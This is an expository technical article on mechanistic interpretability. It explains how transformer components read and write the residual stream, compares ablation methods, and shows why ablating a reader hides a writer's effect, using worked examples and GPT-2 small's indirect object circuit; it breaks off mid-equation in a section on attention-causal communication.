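# How ablating one component hides the components that feed it, and what this means for circuit attribution

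## Residual streams, ablations and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network with many parts that compute separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which of these parts produce a given behaviour. Their most common experiment is ablation, in which they replace one part's output with something uninformative, run the model again and measure how much the model's output changes. If it hardly changes, they usually conclude that the part did not matter for that behaviour. How reliable that conclusion is depends on how the parts pass information to one another.

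### The residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a running vector, a list of $d$ numbers. In GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, $d$ is 768. The vector starts out as the embedding, a learned vector for the token plus another for its position. Twelve layers follow. Each has 12 attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time through a few thousand units called neurons. None of these parts overwrites the vector. Each adds its own output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that reaches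 layer $\ell$ at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c \text{ before } \ell} \Delta_c(i)$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $\Delta_c(i)$ is whatever component $c$ added there. The equation is exact, so the input to any later component splits without remainder into contributions from identifiable sources. A component whose output enters the sum is a writer. A later component that takes the sum as its input is a reader, and most components are both. The last reader is the final output matrix (the "unembedding" in most papers), which turns the finished vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The stream does no computing of its own. A vector that a head adds in layer 3 can change the prediction only by way of something that reads it.

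Most models rescale the vector just before each reader, a step called layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues fold this step into the reader's weights, which is accurate up to a scaling factor that varies with the input. Some recent models also replace the plain sum. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widen the stream into several parallel ones and update them by $X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$, where $F_l$ is the layer itself, $A_l$ merges the streams into one input, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output among them and $B_l$ mixes them. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) builds on a design in which each layer receives a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs. In these designs the coefficients in the sum are no longer all equal to one, but they are still single numbers that multiply whole vectors. Each contribution therefore keeps its direction, and most reasoning about writers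 and readers still applies.

### How heads and neurons read and write

An attention head reads from and writes to the residual stream by matrix multiplication. It reads with the query, key and value matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which each map the stream vector $x_j$ at position $j$ to a much shorter vector, 64 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at an earlier position $j$, normalised across positions, gives an attention weight $A_{ij}$. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors $v_j = W_V x_j$, giving $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. It then writes by expanding $r_i$ to full length with the output matrix $W_O$ and adding the result, $W_O r_i$, to the stream. Since everything passes through 64 numbers, each reading matrix responds to at most 64 independent directions out of 768, and the head can write to at most 64.

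An earlier head can affect a later one through the later head's query, key or value matrix. A change in the query or key alters where the later head attends, and a change in the value alters what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues call these three routes query, key and value composition.

A neuron takes the dot product of the stream $x$ with a fixed vector $r$, applies a nonlinear function $g$, and adds that multiple of a second fixed vector $w$ to the stream. Its whole contribution is $g(r \cdot x)\,w$. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) described $r$ as a key that matches a pattern and $w$ as the value stored under it. Llama, Gemma, OLMo and other newer models use gated neurons, which read two directions and write one (Gerstner and Schütze, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, 2025). In Llama and OLMo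 the contribution is $\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$, where Swish is a smooth function that equals zero at zero. If either dot product is zero, the neuron writes nothing.

Whether a reader picks up what a writer has added depends on direction. Suppose the stream had only two coordinates and stood at (3, 2). A reader with weights (0, 1) computes 0 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 2. If a writer adds (5, 0), the stream moves to (8, 2), but this reader still gets 2. A reader with weights (1, 0) goes from 3 to 8. The horizontal axis is a subspace, a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling, so adding two horizontal vectors or stretching one gives another horizontal vector. Any slanted line through the origin is also a subspace, and a reader with weights (1, −1) returns zero for every point on the diagonal where the two coordinates are equal. A 768-dimensional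 stream has room for many subspaces of many sizes, and two components can use separate ones without affecting each other. When one component writes to a low-dimensional subspace and another reads from it, the two share a channel.

Overlap in real models is usually partial. Adding (5, 0) would have changed the value read by a component with weights (0.1, 1) by 0.5. Some overlap is unavoidable, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions. Their outputs stay in the stream unless a later component adds their negatives.

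### Kinds of ablation

An ablation replaces a component's output with another value, and the measured result can depend heavily on which value is chosen. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write $M_A(x, a)$ for the model run on input $x$ with the value of component $A$ set to $a$. Zero ablation sets $a = 0$. Mean ablation sets $a$ to the component's average output over a set of inputs. Resample ablation sets it to the component's output on another input drawn from that set. The component's effect is the change in the model's output when only that component is ablated.

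Zero ablation is the simplest method but the hardest to justify. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only what varies across the chosen inputs, so the information removed depends on which inputs are chosen. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that both methods can put the model into states that no actual input would produce. Resampling avoids this for the single component but supplies false information. For example, a head that should carry "Mary" may now carry "Alice".

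Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, when it makes later components treat the input as a different one or gives them contradictory signals. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that hurts performance least. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to supply a name, the loss under this optimal ablation was, for the median component, 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of the loss measured by the standard methods on this task came from spoofing. A large effect is therefore weaker evidence of importance than it looks. This problem is separate from the possibility that a small effect conceals a component's importance.

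Researchers also differ in whether they ablate components or connections. Ablating a component replaces its output for every component that reads it, whereas ablating a connection replaces that output for only one of them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give an example where the choice matters. A might affect the output C only through B, or it might affect C directly while B reads from A and adjusts the strength of the signal. Replacing whole components gives the same results in both cases, but replacing single connections distinguishes them. The measured effects can also differ in size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in models with at least 410 million parameters, zero ablation of the source components left accuracy at 35–90%, while zero ablation of connections left it at 0.5% or less.

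The finest-grained ablations edit the weights. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, use the singular value decomposition to write a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, $W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$. Each subcomponent reads one direction and writes one, as a neuron does, and setting its $s_i$ to zero removes it while leaving the rest of the head intact. An edit to the weights applies to every input and every position. The replacement value may matter less for weights than for outputs. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared zeroing the damaged weights with setting them to the average of their matrix and found almost the same change in the model's predictions, because that average is close to zero.

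### Circuits, attribution and two kinds of evidence

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher thinks produces a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. Finding a circuit requires an attribution, a score for how much each component or connection contributes to the output. The direct method is to ablate the components one at a time, which takes a separate run of the model for each. Faster methods estimate all the scores together. For instance, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients uses a pair of inputs, one that elicits the behaviour and one altered so that the right answer differs. It multiplies the difference in a component's activation between the two inputs by the gradient of the output measure, averaged over points on the line between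 the two inputs.

These estimates do not agree well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) ran this method and a second one, relevance patching, on six tasks and five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

Interpretability papers usually defend a circuit using two terms from logic, "necessary" and "sufficient". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Heimersheim and Nanda match each term with an experiment. Noising tests necessity by inserting activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on a normal prompt, to see which ones break the behaviour. Denoising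 tests sufficiency by inserting activations from the normal prompt into a run on the corrupted prompt, to see which ones restore it.

Neither result implies the other, as their example of a logic gate shows. Suppose a component C produces the right output if either A or B works. Noising A alone changes nothing, because B still works, and the same is true in reverse. By the test for necessity both are dispensable, although C depends on having one of them. If C requires both A and B, noising identifies both, but denoising misses them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes more generally that necessity and sufficiency are relative to the interventions and contexts tested. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) is stricter. It holds that a claim of necessity is about what would have happened without the component, and that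 the claim has no definite content until one specifies what stays fixed. On this view, an ablation result is incomplete without a description of the model in which it was obtained.

### The indirect object task

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious error is to repeat "John". Wang and colleagues studied this task in GPT-2 small, which ranks the correct name above the other in 99.3% of cases. The correct name's logit is 3.56 higher on average. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads by working backwards from the output and replacing one set of connections at a time.

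Three groups of heads form the main chain. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first one and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Four inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (layer.head, both counted from zero), act at the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. They attend to the second "John", read the duplication signal there through their value weights, and write it into the stream at the final position. Name-mover heads, chiefly 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, read that signal through their query weights, so they attend less to "John". Most of their attention, 0.59 on average, goes to "Mary", and they write that name in a direction that the final output matrix converts into a high logit.

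The evidence for the links is causal. When Wang and colleagues replaced what the inhibition heads supply to the name movers' queries, attention to the first "John" rose and the margin for "Mary" shrank. A pair of induction heads, which recognise repeated sequences, delivers the same position information by another route. When the researchers fed in false positions from both these and the duplicate-token heads, the drop in the margin was at least 88% as large as when they intervened on the inhibition heads directly. The model also has two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the score of the correct name, and several backup heads that take over the copying mainly when the name movers are removed. When every attention head outside the circuit was mean-ablated, the 26 heads inside it kept 87% of the original margin, so they are nearly sufficient for the task. It is harder to establish whether a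 component is necessary, even for a single head in the middle of the chain.

An inhibition head matters in the intact model because later heads read what it writes. If we ablate all of those heads first, ablating the inhibition head has no effect on the output. A component's conditional effect is the further change in output from ablating it when a stated set of other components is already ablated. This effect can be zero even if the component matters in the intact model.

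## Why a writer has no effect once its readers are gone

A few lines of linear algebra prove that a writer's effect disappears when its readers are removed, and show which conditions must hold for the remaining effect to be exactly zero.

### The vanishing condition

Let component A add $Wa$ to the residual stream $x$, where $a$ is a short vector that A computes from its own input (a single number if A is a neuron) and $W$ is the matrix that expands $a$ to the length of $x$. Every component in a later layer is a possible reader of A. Reader $k$ multiplies $x$ by an input matrix $R_k$, computes something from the result and adds its own output to the stream. We assume for now that the normalisation before each reader divides by a fixed number, which we can fold into $R_k$.

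Now change $a$ to $a'$. Ablating A is one such change, with $a' = 0$ for zero ablation. The first reader's input becomes

$$R_1\bigl(x + W(a'-a)\bigr) = R_1x + R_1W(a'-a).$$

If $R_1W = 0$, the second term vanishes, so the first reader gets the same input as before and adds the same output to the stream. The stream before the second reader therefore still differs from the original only by $W(a'-a)$. If $RW = 0$ for every remaining reader, including the final output matrix, the same argument applies to each in turn, and the logits do not depend on A. This also holds when A is a head that writes at many positions, because the change at each position is $W$ times some vector.

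The condition applies only to the remaining readers because an ablated reader adds a value that no longer depends on the stream. It adds the same value whatever A writes, so the proof needs no condition on its input matrix. If B is the only component with $RW \neq 0$, ablating B makes A meet the condition. B's output can be replaced with anything that stays the same when A changes.

Elhage and colleagues call the product $RW$ the "virtual weights" between two components, since it acts like a direct connection between them however many layers lie in between. Wang rescales its size to a coupling coefficient,

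$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 0 exactly when every direction the reader responds to is perpendicular to every direction the writer can write. Exact zeros occur in artificial models. Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, stores each program variable in its own orthogonal subspace, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) discuss these models in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. In trained models $RW$ is at best small. A writer may still depend mainly on a few readers, because, as Merullo and colleagues found, such models pass some signals through low-dimensional channels.

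The condition is sufficient but not necessary. On a particular input, what A writes may still have no effect through a reader with $RW \neq 0$, for example because the neuron behind that reader is inactive. Adding the same amount to every logit also leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

### The gradient is zero as well

Many attribution methods use gradients instead of ablations, and one might hope that a gradient would pick up a writer that ablation misses. In the model without B it does not. Let $y$ be the logit of interest and $g_k$ the gradient of $y$ with respect to reader $k$'s input $R_kx$. By the chain rule,

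$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a} = \sum_{k\ \text{remaining}} g_k^{\top} R_k W.$$

Every term contains a factor $R_kW$, so the sum is zero under the same condition as before. Integrated gradients give zero too, because the derivative is zero at every point they average over.

The gradient with respect to the weights in $W$, however, is $\bigl(\sum_k R_k^{\top} g_k\bigr)a^{\top}$, which need not be zero. A small change to $W$ could turn A's output towards a direction that some remaining reader responds to, so further training of the ablated model could give A a new use. But a common attribution score multiplies each weight by its gradient and sums over the matrix. That sum equals $\sum_k g_k^{\top}R_kWa$, which is also zero.

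### A worked example

Suppose a stream has two coordinates and the final output matrix reads only the second, so the second coordinate is the logit. Component A adds (3, 0). Component B adds twice the first coordinate to the second, so with A present it adds (0, 6). The rest of the model adds (0, 1), so the logit is 6 + 1 = 7.

If we zero-ablate A, B has nothing to double and the logit falls from 7 to 1. If we zero-ablate B, the 3 stays in the first coordinate, which the output matrix does not read, and the logit is again 1. If we ablate both, it is still 1. A's effect is therefore 7 − 1 = 6, but its conditional effect once B is gone is 1 − 1 = 0. B's effect is also 6, and its conditional effect without A is also 0. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives B's case as one reason a model does not use all its parameters on every input, since some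 parameters read directions in which the current activations have no component.

The pairwise interaction measures how far two components' effects fail to add up. It is the effect of ablating both, minus the two separate effects:

$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B) = 6 - 6 - 6 = -6.$$

$E(A,B) - E(B)$ is A's conditional effect once B is gone, so the interaction also equals A's conditional effect minus its ordinary effect, 0 − 6 = −6. The interaction is symmetric in A and B. In this example, its magnitude, 6, is the part of A's effect that passes through B.

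The interaction has the opposite sign when two parts are redundant. Suppose A and B each output 6, and a later component passes on only the larger of the two. Removing either one leaves the logit at 7, and removing both lowers it to 1. Each has an effect of 0 and a conditional effect of 6, so the interaction is 6 − 0 − 0 = +6. If A and B instead each add 3 directly to the logit, their effects add and the interaction is 0.

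| | B reads A | A and B are redundant | A and B add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, intact model | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Logit without A | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Logit without B | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Logit without both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of A | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Conditional effect of A, without B | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Interaction | −6 | +6 | 0 |

All three models have the same logit when intact and the same logit with both components removed, so only the single ablations distinguish them. With more than two components, larger groups add their own interaction terms.

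When someone ablates components one after another and credits each with the drop it causes, the credit depends on the order. In the first column, removing B first gives B 6 and A nothing, while removing A first gives A 6 and B nothing. Shapley values, which average over all orders, would give each 3.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that any score computed from a single component of the intact model can fail when components are redundant. In their construction, the logits are a base value plus $[q + (1-q)b]\,w$, where $w$ is a fixed direction, $q$ is 1 while the primary path works and 0 after its removal, and $b$ is the activation of a backup. While $q = 1$, the derivative with respect to $b$ is $(1-q)w = 0$, and ablating the backup does not change the logits. A component that connects to nothing can have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect,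 so these scores cannot distinguish it from the backup, even though only the backup affects the logits once $q$ falls to 0.

In the model without B, A has a normal activation, but its derivative and ablation effect are both zero. The same is true of a component whose output no part of the model ever read. No score built from those three quantities can distinguish the two, so telling them apart requires measuring A with B in place.

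### The sign of the interaction in a real circuit

The serial pattern appears clearly in the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 small, where duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads supply the four inhibition heads with information about the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated these heads singly and in pairs on 1,000 prompts, replacing their outputs with those from a prompt in which no name repeats. All 36 pairs of one upstream head and one inhibition head had negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503, meaning that each head had a smaller effect once the other was ablated. The effects shrank but did not vanish, as one would expect when an upstream head has several readers and the experiment removes only one.

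Backup head 10.2 shows the opposite sign. Its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone.

A negative interaction means "serial" and a positive one means "redundant" only if the components help with the task. If B multiplied by −2 instead of 2, the logit would be −5 in the intact model and 1 after any of the ablations. Both single effects and the joint effect would be −6, so the interaction would be +6, although B still reads A. This is why GPT-2's heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the score of the correct name, have only positive interactions with the inhibition heads. Ablating 10.7 improves the margin by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 without inhibition head 8.6. The interaction is positive because 10.7 does less harm when 8.6 is ablated. One needs the single effects as well as the interaction to tell this case from redundancy.

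A negative interaction also doesn't prove that one component reads the other. In a gated neuron, one writer might supply the gate and another the input that the gate multiplies. Removing either takes the neuron's output to zero, so the ablations give 6, 6 and 6 as before, even though the two writers may be in the same layer and have no connection. These results show that A and B each affect this output only when the other is present. Ablating the connection between them would show whether B reads A.

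The chain of A and B is also entirely linear, so the interaction between them does not come from nonlinearity. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define another interaction, between one component and all the paths around it, and prove that it is zero when the later layers act linearly. It is therefore zero for A, even though A's interaction with B is −6. A researcher who computed only each component's interaction with the paths around it would find no sign of the dependence between A and B.

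### What makes the result inexact

Most writers have more than one reader. If the example also has a weak second reader, C, which multiplies the first coordinate by 0.5 and adds the result to the logit, the intact logit becomes 6 + 1.5 + 1 = 8.5 and A's effect becomes 7.5. Without B, the logit is 2.5 and A's conditional effect is 1.5, a fifth of its effect in the intact model. The interaction between A and B is still −6, because 6 of A's 7.5 passes through B. As long as the readers are linear, A's conditional effect is 3 times the sum of the remaining readers' gains, so it shrinks as each reader is removed and reaches zero only when none are left.

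In a trained model, it may be hard to remove a writer's last reader. Wang shows that for a randomly oriented writer and reader, the average of $C^2$ is $1/d$. This gives a coupling of about 0.036 in GPT-2 small, so even unrelated components overlap slightly. Some heads in the first two layers also write to directions that many later heads read. Removing the name movers still leaves an inhibition head with some readers, because heads 10.7 and 11.10 also depend on it. When $RW$ is small, A's change moves a remaining reader's input by at most $\|RW\|\,\|a'-a\|$, where $\|RW\|$ is now the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Later layers can amplify this small change, so a small coupling makes a negligible effect likely but does not guarantee it.

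The final output matrix is a reader that nobody ablates. In the example, it gave the first coordinate a weight of zero. If that weight had been 0.1, the logit without B would have been 1.3, and A would have kept a conditional effect of 0.3. GPT-2's output matrix converts 768 numbers into 50,257 logits and responds noticeably to all but about a dozen directions, so nearly every writer has some direct effect on the logits.

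The direct contribution can also overstate A's effect. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* describes heads and MLPs that clear information from the residual stream after the early layers have used it. Projecting A's output directly through the output matrix then counts a contribution that a later component has cancelled. Ablating that later component would increase A's effect, even though it is one of A's readers.

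Normalisation breaks the assumption more generally. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies learned gains. We can fold the subtraction and the gains into $R$, but the divisor depends on the whole vector, including the parts that no matrix reads. Suppose we apply RMS normalisation, a variant that divides by the root of the mean squared coordinate, to the example's final vector. Without B, the stream ends at (3, 1), the divisor is √5 ≈ 2.24 and the logit is 0.45. Without A as well, it ends at (0, 1), the divisor is 0.71 and the logit is 1.41. Removing A now raises the logit by almost 1, although no weight matrix reads what A wrote. The effect is this large because the stream has only two coordinates. If it had 768 and the other 766 each had size 1, removing A would raise the logit by about 0.6%.

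Some neurons have most of their effect this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied final-layer neurons with large output weights that point almost entirely along directions the output matrix barely reads. These neurons lengthen the vector, which increases the divisor and shrinks all the logits together. The model becomes less confident but usually predicts the same token. The researchers mean-ablated six of these neurons in GPT-2 small and compared the change in loss with and without the divisor held at its original value. Holding it fixed removed most of the effect for some of the six, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

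The usual remedy is to freeze the divisor at its value from the intact run, which makes the proof valid again. But the frozen calculation can differ considerably from what the model would do. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 small twice, once with the divisor frozen and once with it recomputed after removing the head. The average gap was 49% of the average effect. After they fine-tuned the model to work with a constant divisor, the gap fell to zero, as it must when the divisor doesn't change.

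The error matters less in some comparisons. Gong and colleagues measured how much the effects of GPT-2's backup name movers grow when three name movers are removed. About 80% of that growth remained with the divisors frozen, so normalisation explains only a minor part. A conditional effect is worth computing both with and without freezing the divisor, because an effect that disappears when the divisor is frozen came through normalisation rather than through any reader's weights.

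Partial ablation leaves a reader partly working. If we scale B's output by a factor $m$ between 0 and 1, A's conditional effect is $6m$, so at $m = 0.1$ it is still 0.6. Bushnaq and colleagues use such factors to decompose a model's weights into subcomponents. They assign each subcomponent a causal importance $g$ for the current input, then scale the subcomponent by values between $g$ and 1. If B had $g = 0$ and its factor came from a uniform distribution, A's conditional effect would average 3, and some draws would leave B nearly intact. A method that samples many partial ablations therefore measures A's effect while B still partly works, whereas a single full ablation of B hides that effect.

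An attention head needs more care than a neuron, since it reads through its queries, keys and values. Write the stream at position $i$ as $\bar{x}_i + w_i$, where $w_i$ is A's contribution there, and let $M = W_Q^{\top}W_K$. Wang expands the head's attention score between positions $i$ and $j$, up to a constant factor, as

$$\bar{x}_i^{\top}M\bar{x}_j + \bar{x}_i^{\top}Mw_j + w_i^{\top}M\bar{x}_j + w_i^{\top}Mw_j.$$

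A acts through the keys in $\bar{x}_i^{\top}Mw_j$ and through the queries in $w_i^{\top}M\bar{x}_j$. The final term involves both but vanishes if either $MW$ or $M^{\top}W$ is zero, so it adds no further condition. So the head ignores A only if $W_VW$, $MW$ and $M^{\top}W$ are all zero.

So A can still have an effect after an edit to the values alone. Suppose a head attends equally to two positions with values 4 and 0, so it reads 2. If A's signal in the query shifts the attention to 0.9 and 0.1, the head reads 3.6, although A has changed neither value. Setting all the values to zero would make the head's output zero, because any weighted average of zeros is zero. But if a researcher replaces them with values from another prompt, or deletes only the part of $W_V$ that reads A, the attention weights still respond to A and change the output. This exception applies to the main example in the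 literature, the name movers in GPT-2, because they read the inhibition signal through their queries.

### What the zero means for the intact model

In the calculation with A and B, ablating A has no effect in the model without B, but lowers the logit from 7 to 1 in the intact model. The conditional effect and the effect are both correct measurements, but of different models, so a conditional effect of zero does not show that A did nothing in the intact model. It is easy to confuse the two when a table lists a score for each component but not which other components were already ablated.

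Even the true statement describes only the output. Without B, A still computes a 3 and adds it to the stream. For a similar reason, Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish causal importance, which concerns the model's final output, from subcomponent activation, which measures how strongly a subcomponent responds to its immediate input. A subcomponent can respond strongly but have little causal importance if later parts of the model suppress its effect, or if its readers are removed.

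Sometimes A's conditional effect, measured with B ablated, is all one needs. An engineer who will only ever run the model without B can also delete A to save computation, provided that no other task or input uses it. A researcher who wants to know what drives the output that survives B's removal can also leave A out. But the conditional effect is the wrong quantity for explaining how the intact model reaches 7, or for predicting what would happen if A failed while B was working. Deleting A because its conditional effect is zero is also unsafe if B might be restored, since the logit would then be 1 instead of 7.

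## Measured channels between writers and readers

Ablating a reader hides only the part of a writer's effect that passes through it. In a trained model, the size of that part depends on how narrow and how private the channel between them is. A channel is narrow if its signal takes up few of the residual stream's dimensions, and private if few other components read those dimensions. Ablating one reader can hide a writer almost completely only if the channel is private. Most published measurements concern narrowness, which researchers can test by comparing two components, whereas privacy depends on every later component in the model.

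### The composition score

The usual way to look for channels in a model's weights is to compute the coupling coefficient, $C = \|RW\|_F / (\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F)$, which Elhage and colleagues call the composition score. For an attention head, $R$ and $W$ are products of two of its matrices. The key side of a later head, for example, enters as $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, so a key direction that no query ever matches counts for nothing. Wang proves that

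$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared weight on its $k$-th input direction, $q_l$ is the share of the writer's on its $l$-th output direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between the two. $C^2$ is therefore a weighted average of squared cosines. Each of them averages $1/d$ when the two components have random orientations, which is why chance level for $C^2$ is also $1/d$.

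Averaging over so many directions can hide a perfect channel. Suppose a head writes to 64 directions with equal strength, a later head reads 64 directions with equal strength, and the two share one direction out of 768. The shared direction adds 1/64 × 1/64 ≈ 0.00024 to $C^2$, while the unrelated ones add about 0.00126 by chance. $C$ is then 0.039, barely above the chance level of 0.036. If we use singular value decomposition to split the writer into its 64 rank-one subcomponents and score each one, the subcomponent that writes the shared direction scores 0.125 and the others stay near 0.036.

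The score can also be low when the channel is wide. In an example from Wang, a writer and a reader both use every direction of the stream equally. The reader receives everything the writer adds, yet $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$. $C$ measures how selectively two components align, and unless it is zero, it does not give the share of a writer's effect that passes through a reader.

### One- and two-dimensional channels in GPT-2 small

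Merullo and colleagues showed in 2024 that the decomposition works on a real model. Pairs of heads already linked in the indirect object circuit did not have reliably higher whole-matrix scores than random heads, but decomposing the matrices made the links visible. Inhibition head 8.6 has 64 subcomponents, and one of them, 8.6.2, scored five standard deviations above the subcomponents' average when paired with name mover 9.9. The other inhibition heads showed the same pattern. Duplicate-token head 3.0 reached the inhibition heads' values mainly through two subcomponents. Pythia-160m, a model of similar size, has the same kind of one-dimensional channel from its head 6.6 to its head 9.5.

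For key composition they found no such channel. They examined previous-token head 4.11, which marks each token with the one before it, and induction head 5.5, which reads those marks through its keys, but no subcomponent stood out. The two heads are nevertheless connected, because Wang later used undecomposed matrices and ranked 4.11 as the strongest key-composition writer into every induction head in GPT-2 small. Together, these results suggest that the signal spreads over many directions.

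To test whether the channels matter, Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score as head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the top subcomponent of a single inhibition head lowered the score by 7–14%, except in head 7.3, where it made little difference. The drops were modest partly because the other inhibition heads were still writing. When the researchers kept only the top subcomponent of each inhibition head, the average score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the subcomponent with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04. One direction per head carries a little under half of the signal, and it is usually not the direction the head writes most strongly.

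These narrow channels are apparently shared. The researchers measured only name mover 9.9, but report that the choice of name mover made little difference, so the others probably read much the same signal. If so, an inhibition head would keep part of its effect after 9.9 is ablated. The model also uses the channel in other tasks. In one, it must name the item missing from the second copy of a shopping list. The researchers raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86% by setting three inhibition subcomponents according to the position of the right answer. With about ten items, the regions of the subcomponents' three-dimensional space that represent different positions became small and fragmented.

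Name mover 9.9 also has writers outside the known circuit. Heads 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3 each have subcomponents that align strongly with 9.9's query and key matrices. Deleting the subcomponent in 8.3 changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01, although that head seems to direct 9.9 towards plausible continuations in ordinary text. Strong alignment in the weights shows that a signal could pass between two heads, but a particular task may never use that connection.

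### How many writers reach a reader

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) reports that, on any given input, most earlier heads write at least something into the query or key subspace of each later head. This is hard to avoid, because a random 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional stream captures, on average, one twelfth of the squared length of any vector. At that rate, the shares captured by the query matrices of the twelve heads in a GPT-2 small layer add up to the full squared length of whatever an earlier component wrote, and the same is true of their key matrices and of their value matrices. A wider stream gives the same total as long as the number of heads per layer times the size of each head equals the stream's width, as it does in GPT-2 and Pythia. To make a signal private, training would have to turn it away from the subspaces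 that nearly every later head reads.

Most of these contributions are unimportant, however. Franco and Crovella decompose a head's attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ by the singular vectors of its query-key matrix:

$$A'_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_i^{\top}u_k)(v_k^{\top}x_j).$$

They discard the largest set of terms that sums to zero or less, and treat the remaining terms as the signal. When a head puts more than half of its attention on one token, the signal usually has 20 terms or fewer, often just two or three. This was true for both indirect object task prompts and ordinary text. The number depends on what the head does. Head 4.11 mostly uses one direction and inhibition head 8.6 about six, while duplicate-token head 3.0 uses a broad set, presumably because it has to compare whole tokens. *Beyond Components* (2025), which decomposes whole heads, similarly reports that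 most heads are strongly active along only a few singular directions, though inhibition heads and name movers use several.

Restricting the measurement to signal directions also reduces the number of important writers. Many earlier heads seem to contribute to name movers 9.9 and 10.0 when all 64 directions are included, and the known links do not stand out, but with only the signal directions, most contributions are small and head 8.6 is prominent. Similarly, for neurons, Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and found that about a dozen earlier components account for 90% of a neuron's net input. Reaching 90% takes many thousands of components if the absolute sizes of the contributions are summed, so that positive and negative ones do not cancel.

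Franco and Crovella also removed a writer's signal either from one reader's input (local removal) or from the writer's output, so that every later component lost it (global removal). If the channel were private, no other component would respond to the signal, and both removals would have the same effect. In some cases global removal did more damage, presumably because several paths shared the signal. In others local removal did more, presumably because other components altered the signal or compensated for its loss. Either result implies that the signal had other readers. When they removed all the traced signals from heads 0.9 and 0.11, global removal hurt performance substantially and local removal hurt it less.

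In a follow-up, Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, made the search for writers more rigorous. The poster for this work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the goal as the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that, if those components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended where it did. The softmax that turns scores into attention weights makes this hard to compute, so they replaced it with a linear quantity, the score of the attended token $s$ minus the average score of the other tokens available at position $i$:

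$$c = A'_{is} - \frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{j \neq s} A'_{ij}.$$

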